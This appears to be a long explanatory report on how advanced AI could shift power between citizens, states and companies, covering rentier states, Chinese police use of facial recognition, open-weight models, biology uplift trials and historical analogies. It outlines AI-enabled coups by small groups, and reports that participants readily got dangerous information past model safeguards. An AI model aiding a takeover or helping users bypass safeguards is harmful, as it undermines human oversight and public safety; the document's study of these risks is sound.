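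Institutions can evidently protect people whom the state no longer needs as workers or soldiers. The United States did not start to withdraw the vote when it stopped needing a mass army and ended the draft in 1973, which suggests that military service was not all that sustained voting rights. Retired people are also hard for the dependence argument to explain. Most of them neither work nor fight, and they receive large sums from the state, yet politicians court them because they vote.

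These examples offer only limited reassurance. A government without a draft still needed workers and taxpayers, and pensioners live in societies where most other adults work. Advanced AI could remove several kinds of dependence on citizens at once, which no democracy has experienced. Young institutions can also fail quickly. Boix counts 28 countries with competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, but only 13 in 1940.

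Democracies may also have survived because they performed well. Von Knebel cites an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent. He also cites research suggesting that democracies choose their wars more carefully and win more of them. Democracies also seem to handle information better than Soviet central planners did. Von Knebel thinks AI is most likely to erode this last advantage, because AI could let a central government process far more information than Soviet planners could.

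### Oil wealth and rich democracies

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work because they live largely on outside income, typically from oil, instead of taxing their people. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. According to Kulveit and colleagues, citizens who pay no tax become less involved in politics, and the government can use its oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the upper classes. A government that taxed a few highly automated companies might be in a similar position.

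The analogy with oil states has limits. Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes authoritarian rule, because many oil states were authoritarian before anyone found oil there. Comparing each country's politics before and after its oil income arrived would therefore be more informative than simply comparing oil states with other countries. Norway was a stable democracy when its oil income arrived, and it still is one. The order of events may matter a great deal, since today's rich democracies would also have parliaments and courts in place before they faced automation.

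Oil might also affect politics for a reason unrelated to dependence. Von Knebel describes a theory that the rich have more reason to resist democracy when they cannot easily move their wealth. Factory owners can threaten to leave if taxes rise too far, so they have less to fear from letting poorer people vote than the owners of an oil field, which nobody can move. A data centre is also hard to move, but a model's owner can copy it to another country in hours. If the theory is right, AI's political effects should depend partly on whether the profits go to the owners of data centres or to the owners of models.

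The strongest reason for optimism is that rich democracies have very rarely collapsed. Boix compared countries from 1900 to 2017 and found that dictatorships are rare among rich ones. He offers two explanations. Poorer voters moderate their demands when the economy is growing because they don't want to damage it. And as people get richer, an extra tax hurts them less, until they would lose more by blocking democracy than by accepting it.

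Boix's explanation about taxes depends on a strong assumption about how quickly the value of additional income falls as people get richer. If a 10 per cent rise in income adds as much to a millionaire's well-being as to a clerk's, a 10 per cent tax also hurts them equally, and getting richer does not make anyone more tolerant of it. The value of additional income has to fall faster than that for the explanation to work.

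Still, Boix argues in *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads* that incomes ten to fifteen times higher than at the start of industrialisation should soften the political impact of automation. He also expects elected politicians to respond when a new technology harms voters, for example by paying for retraining or restricting the technology. Von Knebel cites research finding that only a fifth of democracies that begin to slide towards autocracy avoid a breakdown. But that figure covers democracies at every level of income, so it doesn't contradict Boix's claim about rich democracies.

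In most rich countries, wealth and dependence on workers grew together. Their economies needed educated workers, and those workers had money, votes and unions. It is therefore hard to tell from the historical data whether wealth protected democracy or whether the economy's need for workers did. Oil exporters are the main group of countries that became rich without needing most of their citizens' labour, and Boix finds that most rich dictatorships are oil exporters. This exception is worrying, but most of these countries had never been democracies, so we cannot infer from them what would happen to an established one.

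Earlier research on Europe also gives a reason not to rely on wealth alone. According to the abstract of an earlier version of *Workers of the world, unite!*, data on when countries extended the vote gave little support to modernisation theory, which attributes democracy to rising income and education. This finding is about how democracies began, so wealth could still help them survive.

Boix describes one way AI could weaken the arrangement. Twentieth-century manufacturers needed healthy, trained workers, so they had a reason to tolerate the taxes that paid for public schools and hospitals. AI companies that employ only a small part of the population may see the same spending as a pure cost.

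### Policing with fewer people

The best direct evidence on AI and political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined 9,267 reports of local unrest from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. They identified more than 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and makers of facial-recognition software. One, signed by a city's police in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

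Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following three months. Places with frequent unrest might differ from quieter ones in other ways, such as having faster-growing economies. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at differences in unrest caused by the weather. These work somewhat like an experiment, because bad weather keeps protesters at home but has no obvious effect on the police's software budget. They found similar results.

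They then tested whether the software reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest led to less of it where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the police's use of the software mattered, and not just how wealthy or modern the place was.

The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of high unrest, a company had produced about 48.6 per cent more software, including software for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Repression can therefore help pay for better AI, which makes repression more effective.

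News reports may miss some unrest, especially in a country with censorship. Beraja and colleagues reply that the Chinese authorities generally do not censor reports of local unrest, and that their counts of unrest are close to those of Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. They do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their study covers one authoritarian state, so it does not show what the same software would do in a country where a court can order the police to stop using it.

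Police forces that bought more facial-recognition AI afterwards hired fewer officers and a larger share of skilled people for desk jobs. This finding bears most directly on the dependence argument because it is a measured case of AI reducing the number of people a government needs to keep control, although the police still needed many of them.

An automated army could weaken citizens much further. To seize a government today, a group needs many soldiers and officials to help or at least stand aside. 80,000 Hours warns that AI could let a small group do it with little or no human help. If each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody in a group of n refuses is 0.95ⁿ. That is about 0.6 per cent for 100 people and 77 per cent for five. These figures are only illustrative because real people influence one another, but replacing most of the participants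 with obedient machines would remove many opportunities for refusal.

Coups are almost unknown in mature democracies, and AI has never carried one out. A government could also keep people in charge of its weapons, or require several officials to approve an order. Plotters might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them. The warning about coups is therefore a forecast about future armies, whereas the Chinese evidence concerns software that police already use.

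### Workers, customers and wealth

Ordinary people influence companies through their work and their spending. Labour receives around 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Workers can strike or take their skills to a competitor, and customers can boycott a company. If AI replaced much of the workforce, people would immediately lose their influence as workers, and they would lose some of their influence as customers as their wages fell. They might also lose the skills they would need to recover, since neither they nor their employers would have much reason to invest in training for jobs that AI was about to take.

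Competition between AI companies would solve only part of this problem. It could give customers cheaper and better products, and Boix thinks cheap automation might let many more people start small businesses. But if AI can replace a translator, she has no more leverage over her employer when ten competing companies sell such systems than when a monopolist does.

A government could maintain people's spending power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. That would protect customers' influence over companies, but citizens would come to rely on the government for income while it was coming to need them less. Boix suggests giving each person capital at birth, with the right to spend only the returns. This might leave people in a stronger position than a monthly payment would, because the government would have to confiscate their property to take it away, and they could challenge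 that in court.

Wealth can also give companies influence over the government. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which AI companies provide most of a government's revenue. Ministers would then have a financial reason to please those companies and much less financial reason to keep the population healthy and educated. If a single company paid 30 per cent of all taxes, a finance minister could worry more about its threat to move abroad than about a protest by a million people who paid none.

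Political donations are one way wealth already enters politics. The richest 0.01 per cent of American households gave 10 to 15 per cent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012, according to figures cited by Boix. This increase came well before today's AI, and donations do not necessarily get donors the policies they want. But it shows that unequal wealth can lead to unequal political participation without any change in who may vote.

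80,000 Hours also considers more extreme possibilities, such as one company or country growing richer than the rest of the world combined, or control of information that prevents people from noticing what is happening. But many of today's powerful people would lose out if a few AI owners took over, so politicians, other companies and the press have reasons to resist.

### Who sets the limits on use?

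Governments rely on soldiers and clerks, who can refuse orders that violate their consciences. If AI did their work, the limits on a government would depend on how the developer had built the model and who was allowed to change it. Some of the power to refuse would then pass from thousands of people to a handful of executives and officials, who may disagree with one another.

Anthropic and the American government already share some control of advanced AI: they jointly review applicants for the least restricted form of Mythos. This arrangement covers who may use a model for cyber security work, but it does not settle whether a company may refuse to let the government itself use a model for a purpose the company opposes.

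The case for letting the government decide is that voters can remove it, but they cannot choose or dismiss Anthropic's executives. A company that could veto the use of essential software could also veto public policy. The case for letting the company refuse is that governments sometimes break the law or abuse their citizens, and a supplier's refusal may stop them when too few human officials remain to do so.

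Both arguments assume that someone oversees whichever side wins. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A company's right to refuse would help citizens only if it refused the right things. For citizens to benefit from a government's right to overrule the company, courts and a legislature would have to be able to find out how the government then used the model.

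## What happens to states if powerful AI is available to almost anyone?

Giving everyone access to advanced AI could prevent a few companies and officials from controlling it. People could use it to organise, check what their government tells them and compete with large companies. But some could also use it to commit fraud, break into hospitals' computers or perhaps build weapons. If a government could not stop them, it would fail to protect anyone's freedom, but if it tried hard enough to stop them, it might end up watching everybody.

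### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty needs both a strong state and a strong society. They picture a country's history as a path across a graph. The horizontal axis is the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise and hold their rulers to account. The vertical axis is the power of the state, meaning its ability to enforce laws, collect taxes and provide services.

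Liberty survives in a band around the diagonal, where neither power is much greater than the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this band the narrow corridor. The area above it is the despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates its people. Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The area below the corridor is the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. Countries tend to stay in the corridor by increasing both powers together. If the police get better at tracing people, for example, courts and newspapers have to get better at exposing police misconduct.

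Weakening the state doesn't automatically make people freer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, compares Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both are mountainous and have strong local loyalties, but the Swiss cantons govern themselves within a reliable legal order, while the Afghan state was so weak that the Taliban could step in and provide a brutal form of order.

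The book gives no coordinates for any country. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had AI models score twelve countries from 0 to 10 on each axis. One model put India at 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state, well inside the corridor, and Lebanon at 4.8 and 1.9, far below it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was perfectly balanced at 3.2 on both axes, but its state has been weak throughout, so balance is evidently not enough. These scores are only illustrations. Changes in the state scores over time barely correlate with changes in an established expert database, although Songhori thinks this is partly because the database measures something narrower.

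In the book's account, the corridor widens as the state and society both grow more powerful. This is a reason for hope about AI, because a technology that strengthened both equally would leave more room for error. The danger is that one will gain power much faster than the other.

### Two ways out of the corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could either let a government watch and control people in far more detail than today or leave it unable to govern, because companies, criminals and ordinary citizens adopt the technology faster than the state does. They define AGI as AI that does at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They examine how both possibilities could affect the decisions of individual officials, the structure of agencies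 and the ways citizens tell a government what to do.

In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this too, and although it is illegal, police officers usually use their discretion to let it go. The software made every such offence visible, and the regulators insisted on perfect compliance. If AI made other small offences as easy to detect, a state could become much more oppressive without passing any new laws. Bullock and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because perfect enforcement would expose bad laws that people tolerate only because nobody enforces them.

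Better AI could also make the state fairer. The American tax authority uses software with fixed rules to open audits of low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for those rules to handle. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. AI that could understand complicated returns might let the authority examine rich people's taxes as closely. But a wronged taxpayer would still need someone to hold responsible, and nobody can punish an AI system the way they can punish an official. If many agencies used the same model, one flaw could produce the same wrong decision in all of them.

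Dividing an agency into separate offices limits what any one person can do. Governments have already moved some work from officials who meet the public to what scholars call system-level bureaucracies, in which software makes routine decisions and few staff handle individual cases. AGI could extend this to work that requires judgement. One system could run an entire agency, copying itself as the workload grew. Bullock and colleagues think the resulting centralisation may be the most important risk, because very few people could control the agency by controlling the system.

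They also describe an alternative in which AI agents fill the separate posts of a traditional agency. This would preserve the division of responsibilities only if different people could instruct and inspect the agents. If one administrator could change all the agents overnight, that person would effectively control every post.

AI could give officials richer feedback from the public by helping them read millions of comments on a proposed law. A more radical idea is the digital twin, a model of a citizen's preferences that could vote on their behalf. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably accept a twin that represented them correctly in 99 per cent of cases. If 50 million citizens did so and each twin had a 1 per cent chance of voting wrongly, about 500,000 votes would be wrong. Random errors would mostly cancel out. But if all the twins used a model with the same political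 bias, the errors could all favour one candidate and change the margin by about a million votes. The model's supplier could therefore have great influence over elections, even if every citizen had their own twin.

All of this is theory about a technology that, by the paper's definition, no government has fully deployed. The Tesla recall and the tax audits show that automation can change how harshly a law affects people, but not which way AGI would push a country.

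### How a state could become absent

Hammond's essays explain why liberal states in particular might fall behind. Constitutions restrict what governments may do with a new technology, but leave private organisations much freer. If somebody invented an almost perfect AI lie detector, an American court could not force a defendant to take the test, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. A company could secretly run the test on a video call with a job applicant. The law also restricts employers' use of lie detectors, but it would be hard to enforce if the test needed only a recording of the applicant's face. Hammond expects these limits, together with faster adoption in the private sector, to weaken liberal governments relative to everyone else.

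Government institutions could next become overloaded. In Hammond's scenario for the early 2030s, AI has become cheap while the American government has hardly changed. People file more AI-assisted lawsuits than the courts can handle. Companies and rich individuals use AI to make their tax affairs too complicated for the tax authority to audit. New drugs pile up at the regulator, and patients buy them on grey markets. This doesn't require everybody to have the best AI. Hammond expects open models to fall further behind the leading private ones by then, but still to become capable enough to cause trouble.

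Bullock and colleagues describe an arms race over legibility, the political scientist James Scott's term for how easily a state can see and record what happens in society. Electronic payments made India's economy more legible than it had been with cash, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new ways to hide. AI could help tax inspectors find a false invoice, but it could also help a fraudster create a thousand companies with plausible directors and accounts.

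People who could no longer rely on public services would look for private ones. In Hammond's scenario, they take disputes to private AI arbitrators, trust commercial ratings instead of food inspectors, and pay for neighbourhood drones and cameras. He cites ride-hailing as a small-scale precedent. In markets such as New York, taxis' share of trips fell from around 90 to 10 per cent in five years, and ride-hailing companies' ratings and tracking replaced much of the taxi commission's work. He imagines that by the 2040s rich cities will be run like companies, with checkpoints at their borders.

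Private alternatives to public services could undermine the state's legitimacy. Someone who already pays for private security and schooling has less reason to vote for the taxes that fund the public versions. Public services then get worse, and more people stop using them. Those who cannot afford private services are left with the weakest public ones and lose their most influential allies. People who switch may not be freer. As Hammond notes, a private company does not have to respect people's rights in the way a government does, and someone who dislikes the rules of a gated city can escape them only by moving.

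But the ride-hailing example also shows how much of the state can survive. Uber weakened taxi licensing but still relied on public roads, driving licences, courts and police. Private arbitration would also depend on enforcement, since someone must be able to seize a loser's money if he refuses to pay. If the state kept that power, private arbitration could even reduce the courts' workload. Hammond's scenario leads to an absent state only if private organisations can also use force without the state's permission.

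History does not clearly support the idea that better information technology weakens governments. Hammond himself cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs reached new areas and made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. The American government has also not always been the last to get new AI, as its access to Mythos shows. But a government can have access to a tool without having reorganised its courthouses around it.

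### How wide access could lead to tighter control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason why a state might become despotic in response to widely available technology. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials such as glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would eventually use one. No government could un-invent the bomb, and the materials would be too common to ban.

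Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world has no effective way to solve its hardest collective problems, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. For weapons that small groups can use, the relevant remedy is preventive policing that stops nearly every attack before it happens.

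An invented example shows how demanding this would be. Suppose a billion people have a tool that can cause a catastrophe, and one in ten million of them tries to use it each year. There would be 100 attempts. If the police stop each one with 99 per cent probability, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

To bring this down to 1 per cent, the police would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts. If only 10,000 people had the tool and each was just as likely to misuse it, there would be one attempt every thousand years, and ordinary policing would be enough.

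Bostrom describes a form of near-perfect policing in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would examine the recordings, and human officers would look into anything suspicious. He presents this as a thought experiment and recognises that it could help a tyrant. If a state built such a system because dangerous AI capabilities were widely available, whoever ran it would be able to watch everyone, and would have the power over citizens that advocates of wide access had hoped to prevent.

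Governments have reacted in this direction to much smaller threats. According to Hammond, China's leaders studied the internet-assisted revolts of the Arab Spring and then invested more in online surveillance. He predicts that governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought facial-recognition AI after local unrest, which fits this pattern, although China was already authoritarian.

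Democracies may be able to restrict a dangerous model instead of watching every user, as the American government did when it was worried about Mythos 5. This works only while somebody can still withdraw the model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so a government that considers one dangerous can only police its users or the materials they need.

The argument also assumes that would-be attackers lack only AI. Suppose that, in the example above, only one in a hundred of them could carry out the physical work. Serious attempts would fall from 100 a year to one, and police who stop 99 per cent of attempts would bring the annual risk down to 1 per cent. The practical obstacles would reduce the risk as much as a hundredfold improvement in policing. Whether AI removes those obstacles is partly an empirical question, which biologists have begun to test.

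### What AI adds for a would-be attacker

Biological attacks are rare partly because, as the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, "most people don't want to do terrorism", and hardly any of those who do are expert biologists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI could supply the missing expertise. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This result did not show whether a beginner could use such answers to do the laboratory work.

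*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. It studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. At random, 77 were given frontier models as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with no one to teach them. The models' safety filters were switched off, so participants had roughly the help that an open-weight model of the same quality would offer.

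Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, so it isn't proof that AI doesn't help.

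Some of the other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a fivefold effect from those models, but a modest benefit is quite likely.

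AI helped beginners far more with biology problems on a computer than with hands-on lab work. Answering a question about an experiment is evidently much easier than making the experiment work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, some of which took many hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study had just 57 participants, but the effect was too large to put down to chance. The models dated from around mid-2025.

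SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, examined the laboratory novices' conversations with chatbots and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. That may help explain why the novices failed. Newer models could remove that obstacle, but they might not help much if the novices lacked manual skills. Novices also seem to get much less from models than the models can provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with 22 per cent for experts without AI and 55 to 61 per cent for the latest models alone. Models that needed less skilful prompting could bring novices' scores closer to those of the models alone.

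A real attack would also be harder than the trial in several ways. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials in secret. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, the virus made in the trial is generally considered simpler to build than influenza and cannot replicate on its own. But a terrorist group might have more than eight weeks, and might recruit someone with training.

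Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026, and the newer evidence covers only parts of the problem. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for synthesising viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. University of Cambridge research from July 2026, described in the Irish Times's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including for designing explosive devices. This confirms that violent groups want AI's help and can get some, but it does not establish how many more people they killed because of it.

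Even a large improvement in novices' laboratory performance might raise the overall danger less than one would think. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future fivefold improvement with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But the same kind of forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share, so their estimate of the danger also deserves caution.

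### The case for open access

Defenders can use AI too, and they greatly outnumber attackers. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, whose team investigates suspicious use of its models, told the Irish Times that the information needed for a bioweapon also serves to create an antidote or vaccine. A small hospital that cannot get into a vetted programme may be able to run an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in its own software. If developers reserve the best tools for large organisations, criminals may attack small ones instead.

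Open-weight models also make their users less dependent on suppliers. A ministry that runs a model on its own computers can test it as often as it likes, adapt it to its own language and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or falls under the control of a hostile government. It can also switch to another open-weight model if the first proves unreliable, provided several are available. However, researchers still cannot reliably explain a large model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters. And if most of a country's agencies adapted the same free model, they could all inherit the same flaw.

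Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues more broadly in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking information. He also uses the example of Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and so helped it remain decentralised. If technology could do the same for everyone else, people would rely less on a central authority for protection, and wide access would not have to lead to the surveillance Bostrom describes.

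This is an attractive answer to Bostrom, but it relies on the state more than it may seem to. Companies will pay to secure their own networks, but they have little reason to clean the air in every school or maintain vaccine factories for a disease that may never appear, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Wide access requires these defences, and an absent state would be bad at providing them.

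Opponents of open release point out that the developer can no longer watch for misuse, close a suspicious account or withdraw the model, and that users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), accept that open models differ in these ways but argue that the proper measure is marginal risk, the additional harm people could do with an open model compared with what they could already do using search engines, closed models and other tools. They found that most existing research did not measure this risk well enough to settle the matter.

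The marginal risk of an open model depends on how well closed models are guarded. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. If people can get this information so easily from closed models, publishing an equally capable model adds less danger. But safeguards can improve, and Anthropic's ordinary safeguards blocked every attempt in its later test of simulated cyber operations. As closed models' safeguards improve, an attacker gains more from an open model.

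Developers may be able to make open models safer before releasing them. O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The model lost little general ability, and it resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use such knowledge when somebody supplied it in a prompt, so the method would hinder a beginner more than an expert with the right documents. The method is also harder to apply to cyber security, where finding a weakness to fix it takes nearly the same skills as finding one to exploit it.

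### Attack, defence and the speed of adoption

The disagreement over open access is mainly about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and how quickly defenders use it. The answer can differ by field. In software, a company can find a flaw once, write a fix and send it to every customer. In biology, someone has to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while a contagious virus spreads without further help from the attacker.

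For a single weakness, the danger depends on a race. Let h be the number of months for which defenders have a new AI capability before attackers get it, and t the number of months they need to use it to repair the weakness. They are then exposed for

t − h months

or not at all if t is smaller than h. Suppose attackers have to wait for an open-weight model that lags the frontier by five months. A software company that repairs its systems in two months is safe from that particular attack. A hospital that needs nine months is exposed for four. If the developer published the model immediately, the company would be exposed for two months and the hospital for nine.

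Finding weaknesses faster doesn't help much if nobody repairs them. Every fix from Anthropic's Project Glasswing still has to reach the computers that need it. Bullock and colleagues describe a similar problem in a tax department that used AI to find fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it flagged did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

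Defenders do not always have to watch the whole population, even when the knowledge is public. Some attackers would need to obtain synthetic DNA, and the United States introduced new rules on ordering it in 2026. Checking these orders affects a small number of companies and laboratories, so it is far less intrusive than Bostrom's cameras. The hardest case for a free society would be a weapon that needed only common materials, like Bostrom's hypothetical easy nuclear bomb. A purely digital attack comes closest to this because it may require only a computer.

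Some governments have started to invest in biological defence. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a weapon. But according to the same article, a relatively small model trained on good biological data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Restricting only the largest frontier models might therefore give biological defenders less warning than it gives software companies, and a few months' head start does little to help a country that needs years to build a vaccine factory.

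## What do earlier general-purpose technologies show?

Printing, steam power, railways and electricity each changed whole economies, and enough time has passed to see who became more powerful as a result. A fairly small group controlled each technology at first. The cases differ in how long that control lasted, how quickly other people learned to use the technology, and whether governments and churches kept their authority.

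### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg and his backers were printing books with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz by the mid-1450s. They could not keep the method to themselves, because a press needed no rare materials and trained workmen took the knowledge with them when they left. By 1500, more than 200 European cities had presses.

*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compares cities that had a printing press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. Over the next century, the cities with presses grew by about 60 percentage points more. If a city without a press grew from 10,000 people to 12,000, a similar city with one would have grown to about 18,000. Dittmar thinks printing helped merchants in particular, because printers sold manuals of bookkeeping and commercial arithmetic.

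Printers may have moved to cities that were going to grow anyway. To allow for this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outwards from there, so nearer cities tended to get presses earlier, but distance should not have affected growth in any other way. Jared Rubin (2014) used the same idea in *Printing and Protestants* to study the Reformation, the movement that split western Christianity after 1517. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600. The method would give misleading results if being near Mainz mattered for another reason. For example, many nearby cities were in the Holy Roman Empire, where local rulers could shelter religious rebels from the pope and the emperor.

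According to 80,000 Hours, the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants. The two studies fit this account, but princes gained as well. Protestant rulers took over monasteries' land and the right to appoint clergy, so many Europeans came under a local political authority instead of a distant religious one. Governments also learned to control printers. In 1557 the English Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, a near-monopoly on printing in return for searching for illegal books. Wide access to printing badly damaged the church's authority, but only after more than sixty years.

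### Steam and British power

James Watt and Matthew Boulton controlled the best steam engines in Britain through a patent that Parliament extended to 1800. Steam spread slowly even after the patent expired. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that it added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect after 1850, some eighty years after Watt's invention.

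Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but people got around these controls. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton machinery in England, left for America in 1789 and helped to build a mill in Rhode Island largely from memory. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to 23 per cent in 1880, then fell to 14 per cent by 1913 as the United States and Germany industrialised.

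Britain's lead was temporary, but the effects of how it used that lead lasted much longer. Steamships allowed the British navy to fight its way up Chinese rivers in the Opium War of 1839–42, and China lost Hong Kong for a century and a half. In Britain, factory owners grew rich, but landed families continued to dominate cabinets for decades.

### Railways and political corruption

Railways cost far more than printing presses, so fewer people could own them. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet's effects on society, compares railways with AI in Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres for AI between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. Railway building took 2.24 per cent of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890.

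Zuckerman writes that if the estimate is roughly right, AI's success would make it the largest bet investors have ever placed. This is true of the yearly rate but not of the total. For AI, eight years at 3.63 per cent of GDP come to 29 per cent of one year's GDP, while twenty years at 2.24 per cent come to 45 per cent. The figure for AI is also mostly a forecast.

Industrialists of the railway age formed alliances called trusts, which let them charge monopoly prices, and they bribed politicians not to intervene. The best-known scandal broke in 1872. A construction company called Crédit Mobilier had overcharged the Union Pacific railway, which the federal government was subsidising, and a congressman had sold the construction company's shares cheaply to his colleagues.

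Zuckerman thinks AI's high costs make a similar concentration of economic and political power likely. A student could start Facebook in a dormitory, but training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He also expects that as AI becomes the main way people find information, AI companies will gain a hidden influence over their choices, unlike anything railway owners had.

The comparison has weaknesses. Railways were not the only source of corruption, since American city bosses also took bribes over gas and street-paving contracts. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that the transcontinental lines received government loans and land grants from the start, which were meant to keep California in the Union during the Civil War. The richest private companies are paying for most of the AI build-out, so they have less reason than railway promoters had to bribe anyone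 for public money. They still want permits, government contracts and lenient rules.

Railway regulation came slowly. Several Midwestern states began limiting railway charges in the early 1870s, after farmers organised. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys across their borders, and a year later Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act. The Act required charges to be reasonable, banned secret discounts for favoured customers and set up a federal commission.

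The commission was weak, and the courts overturned many of its decisions. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek its abolition, reasoning that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Congress did not let the commission set maximum charges until 1906, 37 years after the first transcontinental line opened. Zuckerman also mentions the secret ballot, ballot initiatives and investigative journalism, which widened democratic participation decades after the worst corruption. American democracy recovered from the railway age, but only after many of the farmers who had first complained had died.

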